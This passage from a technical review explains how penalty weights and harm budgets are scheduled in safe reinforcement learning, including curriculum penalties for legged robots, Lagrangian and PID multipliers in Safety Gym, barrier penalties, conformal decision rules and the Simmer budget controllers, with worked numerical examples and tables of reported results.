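At a final w of 0.75, where the behaviour terms count three times as much as the task, both groups of arms had success rates near zero. The second group had first practised the task without any behaviour terms, but lost the skill once the weight became too high. A rising schedule can keep a robot from getting stuck early in training, but it doesn't make up for a final weight that is too high.

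The benefit also depends on the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), a forerunner of this work, found that the two-stage method helped more when the constraint terms had more weight. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) found that adding reward terms in three stages was largely ineffective for autonomous trucks.

### Penalties that shrink after failures

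A time-based schedule requires guessing how quickly the robot will learn. *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024) trained one policy for many legged robots. It raised all penalties linearly from zero over a period set separately for each robot, such as 20 million steps for ANYmal.

Other projects tie the penalties to performance. *OmniH2O* (2024) did this for a humanoid robot that copies a person's movements. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) and *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) did it for large collections of simulated robots. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an ANYmal that learned to place its feet on a planned series of targets.

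| Work | Starting weight | Weight rises after | Weight falls after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniH2O* | 0.5 | Average episode length above 120 | Average episode length below 40 |
| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* | 0 | An episode with no fall and a speed error below 0.4 m/s | Any other episode |
| Bohlinger and Peters | 0 | A successful episode | An unsuccessful episode |
| Atanassov and colleagues | 0 | An episode with at least 10 completed stages of the plan | An episode with fewer than 5 |

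When a robot keeps falling, these rules penalize its other faults less. A plan that lowers caution as an agent improves and raises it again after failures does the opposite. The designers of these rules treat failure as a sign that the problem is still too hard, while a designer who raises the caution weight treats it as a sign that the agent is taking too many risks, and a fall alone doesn't show which is right.

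In GeCCo, each time the robot advances a level, the terrain gets more difficult and the penalty weight for misplaced feet rises by 0.25. The penalty for moving a foot away from a correct position is four times the penalty for a wrong placement. A separate penalty for moving a foot too fast starts only after the robot reaches a certain level. In simulation, the trained policy crossed stepping stones and narrow beams that were not in its training, but Atanassov and colleagues didn't test the penalty schedule separately.

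Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, used a performance-based coefficient c for 50 simulated legged robots. In simplified form, the reward at each step is

r = max(0, r_track + c · (b − r_pen)) + c · b,

where r_track pays for following the commanded speed, b is a small bonus for staying upright and r_pen combines 19 penalties. The reward can never be negative, so a robot can't gain by falling to escape its penalties. But once the penalties outweigh the other terms inside the brackets, worse behaviour costs nothing more. An unskilled robot under full penalties could spend much of its time in that region, where small improvements earn nothing either. Starting at c = 0 avoids this problem.

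With a performance-based schedule, the penalties may also never reach full strength. In the 2025 experiments, the average coefficient over 50 robots ended at 0.88. A robot that kept failing would finish training with low penalties, so its designers would need to check for this before using the policy on real hardware.

### Finding the penalty that prevents movement

Most of these schedules reduce penalties for effort, smoothness or foot placement. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) tested a rising weight on the penalty for falling itself. The experiment used Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a standard simulation in which a two-legged robot crosses pits and other obstacles. The robot gains reward for moving forward and loses it for falling, using its motors or moving its head. A beginner that acts at random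 is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it can learn to stand still.

MacGlashan and colleagues diagnosed the problem with separate value estimates. Most algorithms learn one estimate of the combined future reward that an action will bring. Their method learns one for each component and adds them up:

Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w_mQ_m,

where Q_i is the estimate for component i and w_i is its weight.

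The algorithm improves the policy by shifting each action in the direction that raises Q fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by calculating how much this shift would change without it. Since Q is a weighted sum, that change is proportional to w_i times how sharply the estimate Q_i changes with the action. A component can therefore have a large value but almost no influence if the robot will receive about the same amount from it whichever action it takes.

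Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The estimates for forward progress were close to zero, which showed that the robot was barely moving and that the algorithm predicted little movement. As the robot improved, the reward for moving forward became the stronger influence. In one run by a trained robot, the penalty for falling again had more influence at the edge of a pit and at an obstacle where the robot got stuck.

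MacGlashan and colleagues then held the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 during a short warm-up and raised it towards 1 along a tanh curve, which climbs quickly at first and then levels off. Over ten runs, this schedule significantly increased forward progress during the first 200,000 training updates compared with a constant weight of 1. The method eventually produced good policies without the schedule too, so the benefit was faster learning. The comparison measured distance, not falls, and a robot that receives only 1% of the usual penalty may well fall more often while it learns.

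### When old value estimates go stale

Separate estimates are also useful after a weight changes. Suppose stepping towards a pit has an estimated value of 6 for forward progress and −10 for falling, while waiting is worth 0 on both counts. With a weight of 0.1 on falling, the step is worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is better than waiting. If the weight rises to 1, the step is worth 6 − 10 = −4, so waiting is better.

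An algorithm with a single combined estimate would still have the value 5 after the change and would have to correct it through further training. An algorithm with separate estimates only has to add them up again with the new weights, because 6 and −10 don't depend on the weights as long as the policy stays the same. Once the policy adapts, the robot may approach pits differently and both numbers will change. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the estimates describe the current policy, so they can't predict what the robot will do after it has trained with new weights.

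Stored experience can also become outdated, which may have happened with the simulated car. Freitag and colleagues store the task and behaviour rewards separately and recalculate their sum with the current weight w whenever the algorithm reuses an old step. But they still learn a single combined value estimate, which becomes outdated whenever w changes. They thought a sudden change might destabilise training, but might also be tolerable because the task reward remains part of the new objective. In their tests, switching to the final weight at once worked nearly as well as raising it gradually, so outdated estimates did little lasting harm in these tasks. Deleting the stored experience at the switch made results more variable, although final performance was similar.

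Learning several estimates is harder than learning one. A simple version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method performed worse than the standard algorithm. A better version balances the components' training updates, but it ran at about a seventh of the speed. In a simulation of a four-legged "ant" that rarely fails, the version without balancing made such large errors in predicting the consequences of failure that training became unstable. A separate estimate for harm may therefore be least reliable where serious harm is rare.

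### Training where falls are expensive

Low early penalties make sense in a simulator, where a robot that falls can simply be restarted. Hwangbo and colleagues simulated nine days of walking practice for ANYmal in four hours. The real robot ran only finished policies, and by the end of their training the penalties were nearly at full strength. With a decaying schedule, the penalties would have been weakest just before the policy reached the hardware.

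Many of the penalties also aren't meant to prevent catastrophes. Limits on torque, sudden movements and impacts protect the machine from wear and damage, while penalties for a bent posture or an uneven gait mostly improve the way it moves. A simulated robot can ignore these for the first few million steps without harming anything. The success of starting with small penalties here is therefore weak evidence for doing the same with, for example, a penalty for injuring bystanders in training among people.

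When a physical robot learns to walk, the early falls happen to real hardware. Bohlinger and Peters give safety, wear and the time required as reasons why training directly on real robots is often impractical. A designer who has to do it anyway could follow the ANYmal reward and apply the full penalty for falls from the first episode, phasing in only the penalties for effort and style. This won't always be enough, because in the Bipedal Walker experiment it was the penalty for falling that discouraged movement.

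Designers can also get a robot moving without lowering the penalty for falls. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) added a small penalty for waiting far from the target, so the robot could no longer avoid penalties by standing still. *Gait in Eight* (2025), which trained a real four-legged robot, made the task easier at first. The robot started by walking backwards, the easiest direction for it to learn, and the researchers added a neighbouring direction each time it reached 95% of the target speed. This kind of curriculum lets a robot practise while the penalty for harm stays high, as does training in simulation before using the real machine. A limit on harm that tightens during training would carry the same early risk as a rising penalty, because it permits the most damage when the robot is least skilled.

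## Safety Gym: a weight that rises after violations and falls when the agent is safe

Safety Gym is a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. In a standard training method for these tasks, the designer sets a budget for how much harm the robot may cause. The method measures harm during training, raising the caution weight while harm is above the budget and lowering it while harm is below. By contrast, the schedules for walking robots lower the penalties when a robot keeps failing.

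### Robots among hazards

The robots range from Point, which is little more than a moving dot, to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. In the goal task, a robot earns a little reward for moving towards a marked spot and a lot for reaching it, after which a new spot appears. In the button task, it must touch whichever button is highlighted. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Safety Gym scatters hazards at random, often between the robot and its goal, and adds to the cost when the robot touches one. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that a hazard doesn't necessarily slow the robot down. The task reward therefore gives the robot little reason to avoid hazards. With a caution weight of zero, it would learn to drive straight through them, whereas McDuff and Kapoor's car still lost 10 points for a crash after its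 pulse reward had faded.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite, added more robots and introduced running tasks with a speed limit. They set the limit on safety cost at 25 per episode. When they trained robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and no safety term, the Point robot had an average cost of 48 on the easier goal task, and a wheeled robot called Car reached 399 on the easier button task.

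### A weight that follows the measured cost

To keep cost within the budget, the algorithm treats the caution weight λ as a multiplier and updates it after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − budget)).

The number η is the multiplier's learning rate. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 60 and η = 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If the cost in the next round is 15, the weight falls by 0.1. The weight stops changing only when the cost equals the budget, or when the weight is already zero and the cost is below the budget. Developers of chat assistants have used the same update, with a score for harmful answers as the cost.

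This method solves the constrained form of the problem without anyone having to guess how heavily to penalize harm. It also separates two kinds of failure that the walking-robot schedules combine. The caution weight falls when a robot fails to reach its goal but touches no hazards, which lets it take more risks, and rises when a robot reaches many goals by driving through hazards.

The weight can rise much faster than it falls, because cost can exceed the budget by hundreds but can never be more than 25 below it. At η = 0.01, Car's cost of 399 would raise the weight by 3.74 in one update, while a robot with no cost would lower it by only 0.25.

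### Why the cost swings back and forth

The weight keeps rising as long as cost is above the budget of 25. It therefore peaks when cost returns to the budget, by which time it should already have come down.

As a simplified example of the effect, suppose that a robot's cost holds steady when λ is 1. Each 0.1 above 1 lowers the cost by 2 before the next measurement, and each 0.1 below 1 raises it by 2. Training begins with λ at 1 and a cost of 60.

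| Update | Measured cost | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 53 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 50 | 1.14 |

The cost reaches its budget at the fourth update, but the weight is 1.78 by then and pushes the cost down to zero. The weight falls slowly while the robot is over-conservative, and reaches its lowest point at the eleventh update, just as the cost is about to exceed the budget again. By the fifteenth update, the cost is back at 50.

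Stooke and colleagues saw this pattern in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. On a button task with Doggo, cost and weight rose and fell throughout training, with the weight a quarter of a cycle behind. *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) likewise compares the plain multiplier method's cost curves to sine waves.

The mathematics explains the resemblance. Let x be a single adjustable number in the policy, f(x) the quantity to minimise (here, the negative of the task reward) and g(x) the excess of cost over budget. If x and λ both change continuously, with λ growing at the rate αg(x), x obeys

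ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)g′(x) = 0,

where ẋ is the speed at which x changes, ẍ is its acceleration and g′ is the slope of g. This has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring's pull towards the budget, and A = f″ + λg″, which depends on how the two functions curve, acts as friction. When A is small, x swings past its target many times before it settles.

Raising the learning rate makes the swings smaller and faster. When Stooke and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.1, the oscillations in cost disappeared, but the robot earned less task reward. The weight was jumping between extremes, so in many updates the robot learned almost nothing about its task.

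### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Engineers have long dealt with similar swings in thermostats and other machines by means of a PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues applied one to the caution weight:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the measured cost minus the budget, I is the running total of Δ, which can't fall below zero, and ∂ is the recent rise in cost. The three K values set the strength of each term.

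The integral term, K_I I, is the same as the ordinary multiplier, with K_I in place of η. It accumulates past violations, so it can keep the weight above zero once the cost has reached the budget, which the other two terms can't do. In the example, the robot needs a weight of 1 to hold its cost steady. With only a proportional term of strength 0.03, the weight would reach 1 only when the cost was about 33 over budget, so the cost would settle at about 58.

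The proportional term, K_P Δ, depends on the current excess and is zero when the excess is zero. Adding it to the example with K_P = 0.03 raises the first weight from 1.35 to 2.40. The cost then falls from 60 to 32, 19 and 15, and the weight is just below 1 by the fourth update. The cost then rises to 25 by about the eleventh update and stays there. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β changes the friction from A to A + βg′(x)². Because the square is never negative, the term can only add friction.

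The derivative term, K_D ∂, responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the budget. Under the plain rule in the example, the cost rose from 10 to 20 between the tenth and eleventh updates. A derivative term with K_D = 0.05 would have added 0.5 to the weight while the robot was still within its budget. Stooke and colleagues set ∂ to zero when cost falls, so the term never discourages an improvement. They also smooth the measurements and calculate the rise over 15 rounds of training, because random hazard positions make the measured cost fluctuate.

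Because the weight can change rapidly, Stooke and colleagues learn separate estimates for reward and cost, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the two-legged walker.

### Keeping reward and cost on the same scale

A large λ also makes each training update larger, which can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

(R − λC) / (1 + λ).

The two weights now sum to one, so at λ = 9 the task reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9. The robot learns its task slowly when λ is high, which helps explain why large swings in the multiplier reduced the task reward.

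The right value of λ also depends on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies every task reward by 10, λ has to be 10 times as high for the same behaviour, and all the controller's settings have to change with it. To remove this dependence, Stooke and colleagues compare the gradients of reward and cost, meaning the changes to the policy that each would make on its own. They multiply the cost gradient by

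β = (length of the reward gradient) / (length of the cost gradient).

If the reward gradient has length 10 and the cost gradient has length 2, β is 5. A weight of λ = 1 then gives both the same influence on the update, so the chosen weight is closer to the effective one. Stooke and colleagues tested this by multiplying the rewards in a Point goal task by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learning curves were nearly identical with the correction, while training went very differently in the three cases without it.

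### How well the controller works

Stooke and colleagues measured safety during training by adding up the cost above the budget over all rounds. A policy that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 averages 25, but this measure still counts the excess from every round that goes over budget.

The experiments covered a wide range of learning rates on four tasks, with four runs for each setting. For learning rates below 0.1, adding a proportional term reduced the total excess on all four tasks. On a harder goal task with Doggo and a budget of 50, proportional strengths of 0.25 and 1 removed most of the visible oscillation at learning rates above 0.0001. Task reward stayed fairly high up to a rate of 0.1. A designer could thus choose a rate from an almost thousandfold range, which helps because the best rate is hard to know beforehand.

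The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on Doggo's button task. In another test, the researchers raised Point's cost limit from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. With a derivative term, the cost rose gradually to the new limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to notice a problem.

Later comparisons are less favourable. Ji and colleagues found that the PID version spent less of its training far above the budget than the plain multiplier did, but their results for the finished policies are mixed. Each cell in the following table gives task reward and then cost, and the budget is 25.

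| Task | No safety term | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 26.3 / 48.2 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 8.2 / 26.3 |
| Car, goal | 32.6 / 58.9 | 14.6 / 9.8 | 1.0 / 61.7 |
| Doggo, goal | 43.1 / 57.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 121.2 / 171.2 | 68.1 / 27.7 | 109.3 / 22.9 |

The PID version clearly did better with the swimming robot and worse with Car. Doggo became too cautious with both methods, giving up at least 95% of its reward to bring its cost to zero, although the limit was 25. Ji and colleagues used the same PID strengths for every task, with a proportional strength of 0.1, so better tuning might improve some of these results.

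However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID and plain versions even after considerable tuning. In its Car goal task, the PID version had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but its rare failures were more severe, with the worst 1% of episodes starting at a cost of 83, against 64 for the plain version.

Researchers are still working on the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the plain and PID multipliers as special cases of a broader controller that continuously estimates unknown influences on cost and compensates for them. This controller reduced oscillation further in simulation.

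### High and low starting weights

A multiplier eventually corrects a bad starting value, but the robot learns under that value until then. Ji and colleagues say that a high start makes early exploration safer but can keep the robot from completing its task, while a low start delays the search for safe behaviour. This is plausible, but they don't compare starting values to support it. In their own single-robot runs with a plain multiplier, the multiplier started at 0.001, which is almost no caution.

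Because the update is lopsided, a weight that starts too high takes longer to correct than one that starts too low. Suppose the budget is 25, η = 0.01 and the task needs a weight of 1. If the weight starts at zero and the robot's cost is 60, the weight reaches 1 in three updates. If the weight starts at 10 and the robot responds by standing still, its cost is zero, so the weight falls by 0.25 per update and takes 36 updates to reach 1. By then the robot may have forgotten how to move, or never learned. But starting low permits the most harm early in training, as the walking robots' rising penalties do.

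A weight that starts low tends to rise early and decline later. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in models that improve by reading the history of their earlier episodes. In the navigation and speed-limit tasks, the average weight peaked within the first three episodes and then declined slowly. In a simpler task called DarkRoom, it peaked around the tenth episode. The later decline resembles a decaying caution weight, but it depends on the agent's measured safety and would reverse if the agent became unsafe.

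The same work also tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. Agents kept more than 75% of the task reward they earned without any caution at multipliers up to 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in a Car goal task and 30 in a Point goal task. A fixed weight copied from one task to another could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30, which is a strong argument for setting the weight from measurements.

### Penalties that begin before the limit

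A multiplier that starts near zero rises only after the robot has exceeded its cost limit. Two recent methods instead make the penalty depend directly on how close the robot is to that limit. Because they don't add up past violations, their penalties can fall as soon as the cost does.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call their method incrementally penalised PPO. Let x be the estimated excess over the budget, which is negative when the policy is safe. The method adds η·h(x) to the quantity that training minimises, where η is now a fixed penalty strength and

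h(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

Above the limit, each extra unit of cost adds η to the loss. Below the limit, reducing the cost still lowers the loss, but by less the further the cost falls. With α = 0.5, the slope of the penalty is 37% of its full value at x = −0.5 and 5% at x = −1.5. A robot that is already very safe therefore has almost no incentive to give up task reward for more safety.

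The parameter α determines how far this incentive reaches. In tests with two simulated running robots, α = 0.5 kept the cost within the budget at a reasonable reward, while α = 0.1 earned more reward but led to frequent violations. Raising α above 0.5 made little difference to safety. Hazra and colleagues nevertheless used 0.1 for the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, where their method earned competitive rewards but often exceeded the limit during training. The method had the fewest violations overall in the running tasks and in a third set of simulations.

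Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier, a penalty that grows ever more steeply as the robot approaches the limit. If s is the remaining distance to the limit, the barrier acts like a caution weight of

1/(τs), but never more than τ,

where the designer chooses τ. With τ = 2, the weight is 0.05 when the robot is 10 units below its limit and 0.5 when it is one unit below. It reaches its maximum of 2 at a distance of a quarter of a unit. If the task needs a weight of 1, the cost settles half a unit below the limit, so the method builds in a small safety margin. Yang and colleagues also add a small reward for exploring actions that strongly affect cost, which switches on only near the limit.

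They compared the method with a plain multiplier on four speed-limited robots, with six runs each. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Budget | Multiplier: reward | Multiplier: cost | Barrier: reward | Barrier: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 ± 164 | 259 ± 40 | 1,342 ± 59 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 ± 543 | 295 ± 61 | 3,572 ± 271 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 ± 374 | 467 ± 110 | 3,752 ± 228 | 449 ± 8 |
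| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 ± 1,634 | 515 ± 294 | 3,747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 |

The barrier kept the average cost within the budget in all four cases, while the multiplier did so only for Walker. The barrier's costs also varied much less between runs. This is good evidence for applying a penalty before the cost exceeds the budget in tasks where speed and cost are closely linked, although the exploration reward may explain part of the improvement.

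Both methods require the designer to choose how strong the safety penalty can get, which an ordinary multiplier makes unnecessary. The barrier's weight can't exceed τ, and Hazra and colleagues' proof requires a penalty strength at least as high as the weight that solves the constrained problem. If a task needs more caution than the designer allowed for, the cost will stay above the budget, whereas an ordinary multiplier would keep rising.

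### Raising caution after a single failure

The updates in Safety Gym use average costs from whole batches of episodes. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, proposed a similar rule that can respond to every single decision of a system already in use. If higher λ means more caution, the rule is

λ ← λ + η(loss − target).

The loss is a number between 0 and 1, and the target is the average loss the designer will accept. Suppose a failure counts as 1, a clean step as 0, the target is 5% and η is 1. A failure raises λ by 0.95 and a clean step lowers it by 0.05, so 19 clean steps undo one failure. λ therefore returns to where it started when one step in every 20 is a failure, which is the 5% target.

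After t steps, λ has changed by η × (number of failures − 0.05t), where 0.05t is the target number of failures. If λ can't rise above some ceiling, the number of failures beyond the target can't grow without limit either.

The ceiling exists only if enough caution prevents enough failures. Lekeufack and colleagues require a level λ_safe with the following property: whenever λ stays at or above it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. A moving robot may need several steps to get out of someone's way, and K allows for this delay. Under this condition, and if λ does not start far above λ_safe, the average loss after t steps is at most

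target + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/t,

where λ₁ is the starting weight and t is at least K. With λ₁ = 0, λ_safe = 5, K = 1 and η = 1, the average is at most 11% after 100 steps and 5.6% after 1,000. The proof makes no assumptions about how the world behaves or how good the system's predictions are. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) uses the same condition and bound for several robots that share a space.

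If no such level exists, the guarantee fails. A robot in a dense crowd may collide with people even when it stands still, and λ would then rise indefinitely without making anyone safer. The same would happen if greater caution made the robot fail more often.

The guarantee also covers only the average. The plain form of the rule has no floor on λ, so 1,000 clean steps lower it by 50, and it takes 53 consecutive failures to bring it back. Those failures would still fit the 5% target over the whole period. A floor at zero prevents clean steps from building up an allowance for later failures in this way. The floor can only raise λ, so it doesn't weaken the bound when λ_safe is positive.

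Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot that crossed a busy area while recorded pedestrians walked around it. At every step, the robot planned a path that balanced the distance to its goal against the distance to people, with λ as the weight on avoiding people. It avoided collisions when η was high enough but hit people when η was close to zero, because λ then rose too slowly. The bound is also weaker when η is small. In the example, lowering η from 1 to 0.1 raises the limit on average loss after 1,000 steps from 5.6% to 10.1%.

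A high η was harmful in Safety Gym, where the policy needs many training updates to respond to a new weight. The pedestrian-avoiding robot could plan a different path at the next step, so a large correction had less time to cause an overshoot. A rule that reacts strongly to each failure therefore works better in a system that can change its behaviour without further training.

### More weight for scenes where a car failed

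*CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also raised a weight after failures, but did so by training a driving model more on the scenes it had handled badly. The model learned to imitate human driving in 92,772 recorded scenes. A benchmark combined collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort into a score from 0 to 100.

The researchers trained the model in five passes through the scenes, weighting every scene equally in the first. Before each later pass, they tested the model on every scene. If it scored more than one point below the human driver, they gave that scene twice the weight of the others. A scene went back to the lower weight once the model handled it well. They then rescaled the weights to average 1. If a quarter of the scenes had the double weight, those would be weighted 1.6 and the rest 0.8, so the rest counted for less than in the first pass.

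The changing weights raised the average score on 12,146 test scenes from 85.863 to 86.462. Each figure comes from one training run, so the 0.6-point gain is only modest evidence that the weights helped. The rule responded to any kind of poor driving, including slow progress. It changed how much each scene counted without changing the balance between task and safety.

A second version gave double weight only to scenes where the model did worse than the human driver on collisions or staying on the road. It also saved time by using predictions made during training instead of a separate test. Repeating dangerous scenes more often did not make this model safer, and its total safety cost on 497 validation scenes was the same as with the original rule. Its overall score was slightly lower, at 87.534 against 87.611.

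Ma and colleagues also tested a more direct approach in a later stage, where they used reinforcement learning to improve the planned path. One part of their model corrects the car's position and another corrects its heading. They added a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, first while training the position part and then, in a separate experiment, while training the heading part.

| Extra penalty | Scenes with a collision failure | Scenes with a road failure | Average safety cost | Score |
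|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 497 | 0.0567 | 88.837 |
| On position | 208 | 502 | 0.0575 | 88.682 |
| On heading | 201 | 522 | 0.0585 | 88.655 |

The penalty on heading reduced collision failures by three but increased road failures by 25. The penalty on position slightly increased both. After correction for the two comparisons, chance could explain the differences in score, so the results don't show that the penalties did harm, only that penalizing failures more heavily doesn't reliably reduce them.

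The original reward already fell to zero for a serious collision or for leaving the road, so the extra penalty may have added little information. The penalty also combined both failures into a single sum, so fewer collisions could offset more road departures. If each failure had had its own budget and multiplier, an increase in road departures during training would have raised the weight on staying on the road, regardless of collisions.

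## A limit on harm that starts strict and is loosened during training

A multiplier method turns a limit on harm into a caution weight, so a designer who wants caution to decline during training can schedule the limit and let the algorithm set the weight. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in a method called Simmer, which starts with a strict limit and loosens it in stages. Two of its versions can tighten the limit again after violations. Other researchers start with a loose limit and tighten it.

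### From a budget to a weight

The original delivery robot example shows how the two are linked. Careful driving earns a reward of 6 and causes 1 unit of harm, while fast driving earns 10 and causes 4. If the robot may choose randomly between the two policies, its best plan depends on the limit on harm as follows.

| Budget | Best plan | Task reward gained per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
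| Below 1 | Mix idle and careful | 6 |
| Between 1 and 4 | Mix careful and fast | 4/3 |
| Above 4 | Always fast | 0 |

The last column is the shadow price, the weight that a multiplier method has to find. Loosening the budget from 0.5 to 2 lowers this weight from 6 to 4/3. The weight never rises as the budget grows, because the best plan uses the first units of permitted harm where they add the most task reward.

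The link is less exact during training because a multiplier takes time to adjust to a new budget. The multiplier can also fall to zero under a very tight budget if the robot has not yet learned to move and so causes no harm.

A scheduled limit can end at the level of harm the designer will accept, so it doesn't need a minimum weight. The starting limit is harder to choose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that a plain multiplier method with a limit of 20 earned a reward of 23.5 on a goal task, but only 1.8 on a pushing task and 2.6 on a button task.

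A looser limit cannot lower the best achievable reward, since every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. Trained agents mostly follow this pattern, but a learning algorithm may not find the better policies that a looser limit allows. *HASARD* (2025), a set of tests for agents that learn from images, found lower rewards under tighter limits with a plain multiplier. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands played the piano under four different limits on motor power. The two stricter limits reduced playing accuracy with one algorithm, but the loosest limit gave the lowest accuracy with another.

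### Showing the agent what remains of its budget

Many safe training methods measure the cost of an episode without showing the running total to the agent. Simmer adds this information to what the agent observes, using a variable from *Saute RL*, an earlier method by several of the same researchers. The variable z starts each episode at the budget d. After a step with cost c, it becomes

z ← (z − c)/γ,

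where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 1, z is simply the budget minus the cost so far. With γ slightly below 1, z grows a little at each step because later harm counts for less. The episode is within its limit if z is not negative at the end.

Sootla and colleagues show why this variable is needed with the example of a robot crossing a hazardous area, where every unit of time adds to its total harm. Two routes stay within the limit, and they intersect partway. Suppose the limit is 10. The first route adds 7 units of harm before the intersection and 2 after it, and the second adds 2 before and 7 after, so each totals 9. A robot that switches from the first route to the second totals 14. If the second half of the second route is the quicker way to the goal, the robot should take it with 8 units left but not with 3. Its position is the same in both cases, so it needs z to choose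 correctly.

The variable z also makes the budget easy to change, because only z's starting value has to change. An agent that has used 15 units of a budget of 25 has 10 left, the same as at the start of an episode with a budget of 10. So some of what it learned under the stricter limit may still be useful.

Simmer can limit the average cost, using a multiplier as in Safety Gym, or it can limit the cost of every episode. With the per-episode limit, once z drops below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at each step instead of its task reward. A tighter budget makes this penalty start sooner but doesn't make it larger.

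### Two controllers for the budget

In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues noticed that stricter limits on harm usually led to smaller bursts of harm. They suspect that an agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, so a strict limit at the start should reduce the damage it does before then. They built two controllers that start with a strict limit and loosen it during training.

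PI Simmer follows a reference schedule that the designer writes in advance, and corrects it for measured cost. The name refers to the proportional and integral terms that Stooke and colleagues used to control the caution weight. After each epoch, a round of data collection and training, the controller calculates the error

e = reference budget − measured cost

and changes the budget by

K_P e + K_I × (sum of recent errors),

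up to a maximum step in either direction. When cost is above the reference, e is negative and the budget shrinks.

The pendulum experiments used K_P = 0.01 and K_I = 0.005. If the reference is 10 and the cost is 30, the budget falls by 0.3 after one epoch, ignoring the smoothing in the full version. If the cost stays at 30, the budget falls by another 0.4 after the next epoch, because the sum of errors has doubled.

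The sum also keeps growing while the budget is already changing at the maximum rate, so it can push the budget in the same direction long after the cost has changed. The full version of PI Simmer counters this by feeding the excess back into the calculation. Without this correction, the budget always changed at the maximum rate and there were more violations. Heavy smoothing of the errors also did harm, because the controller filtered out isolated violations and they kept happening.

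With Q Simmer, the designer provides a list of budgets but no timetable. The controller learns when to move one place down the list, stay, or move one place up, and it receives a reward for each choice.

| Measured cost | Tighten | Hold | Loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearly below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Q-learning uses these rewards to estimate the value of each move at each budget. The controller usually makes the move with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The estimates depend on the current budget but not on whether the agent has just broken it. In the pendulum experiments, each result moved an estimate only 5% of the way towards its new value, so the controller could need several violations at one budget before it learned to tighten the budget. A fixed rule that applied the table directly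 would react immediately.

### The pendulum experiments

The agent's task was to swing a pole upright and balance it. A range of angles, mostly on one side of upright, added to the cost, so the agent had to swing the pole up from the other side.

In the first experiment, the limit applied to every episode. Sootla and colleagues compared both controllers with the same learning algorithm using a fixed budget. All three agents could observe the remaining budget, so the comparison tests only the schedule. After an initial burst of violations, both controllers exceeded the limit in few episodes, far fewer than the agent with a fixed budget. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but its designers had also specified when the budget should change. This experiment is the best evidence that Simmer's schedule makes training safer, although it used only one very simple task.

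A second experiment used a limit on average cost and a plain multiplier, with three runs of each version. Without the added variable, training had trouble converging. With the variable and a fixed budget, the average cost almost never exceeded the limit. Adding a schedule reduced violations a little further, but at the final budget of 35 the violation rate was about the same with and without the schedule. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variable, though Sootla and colleagues had not tuned the version without it.

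Sootla and colleagues found a similar benefit from the variable in a navigation task with one large hazard in front of the goal, this time with a PID multiplier. The variable lets an agent track how close it is to the limit during an episode, instead of learning only afterward that it exceeded the limit. They conclude that their two controllers may be unnecessary for average limits in tasks this simple.

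### Less harm during training in Safety Gym

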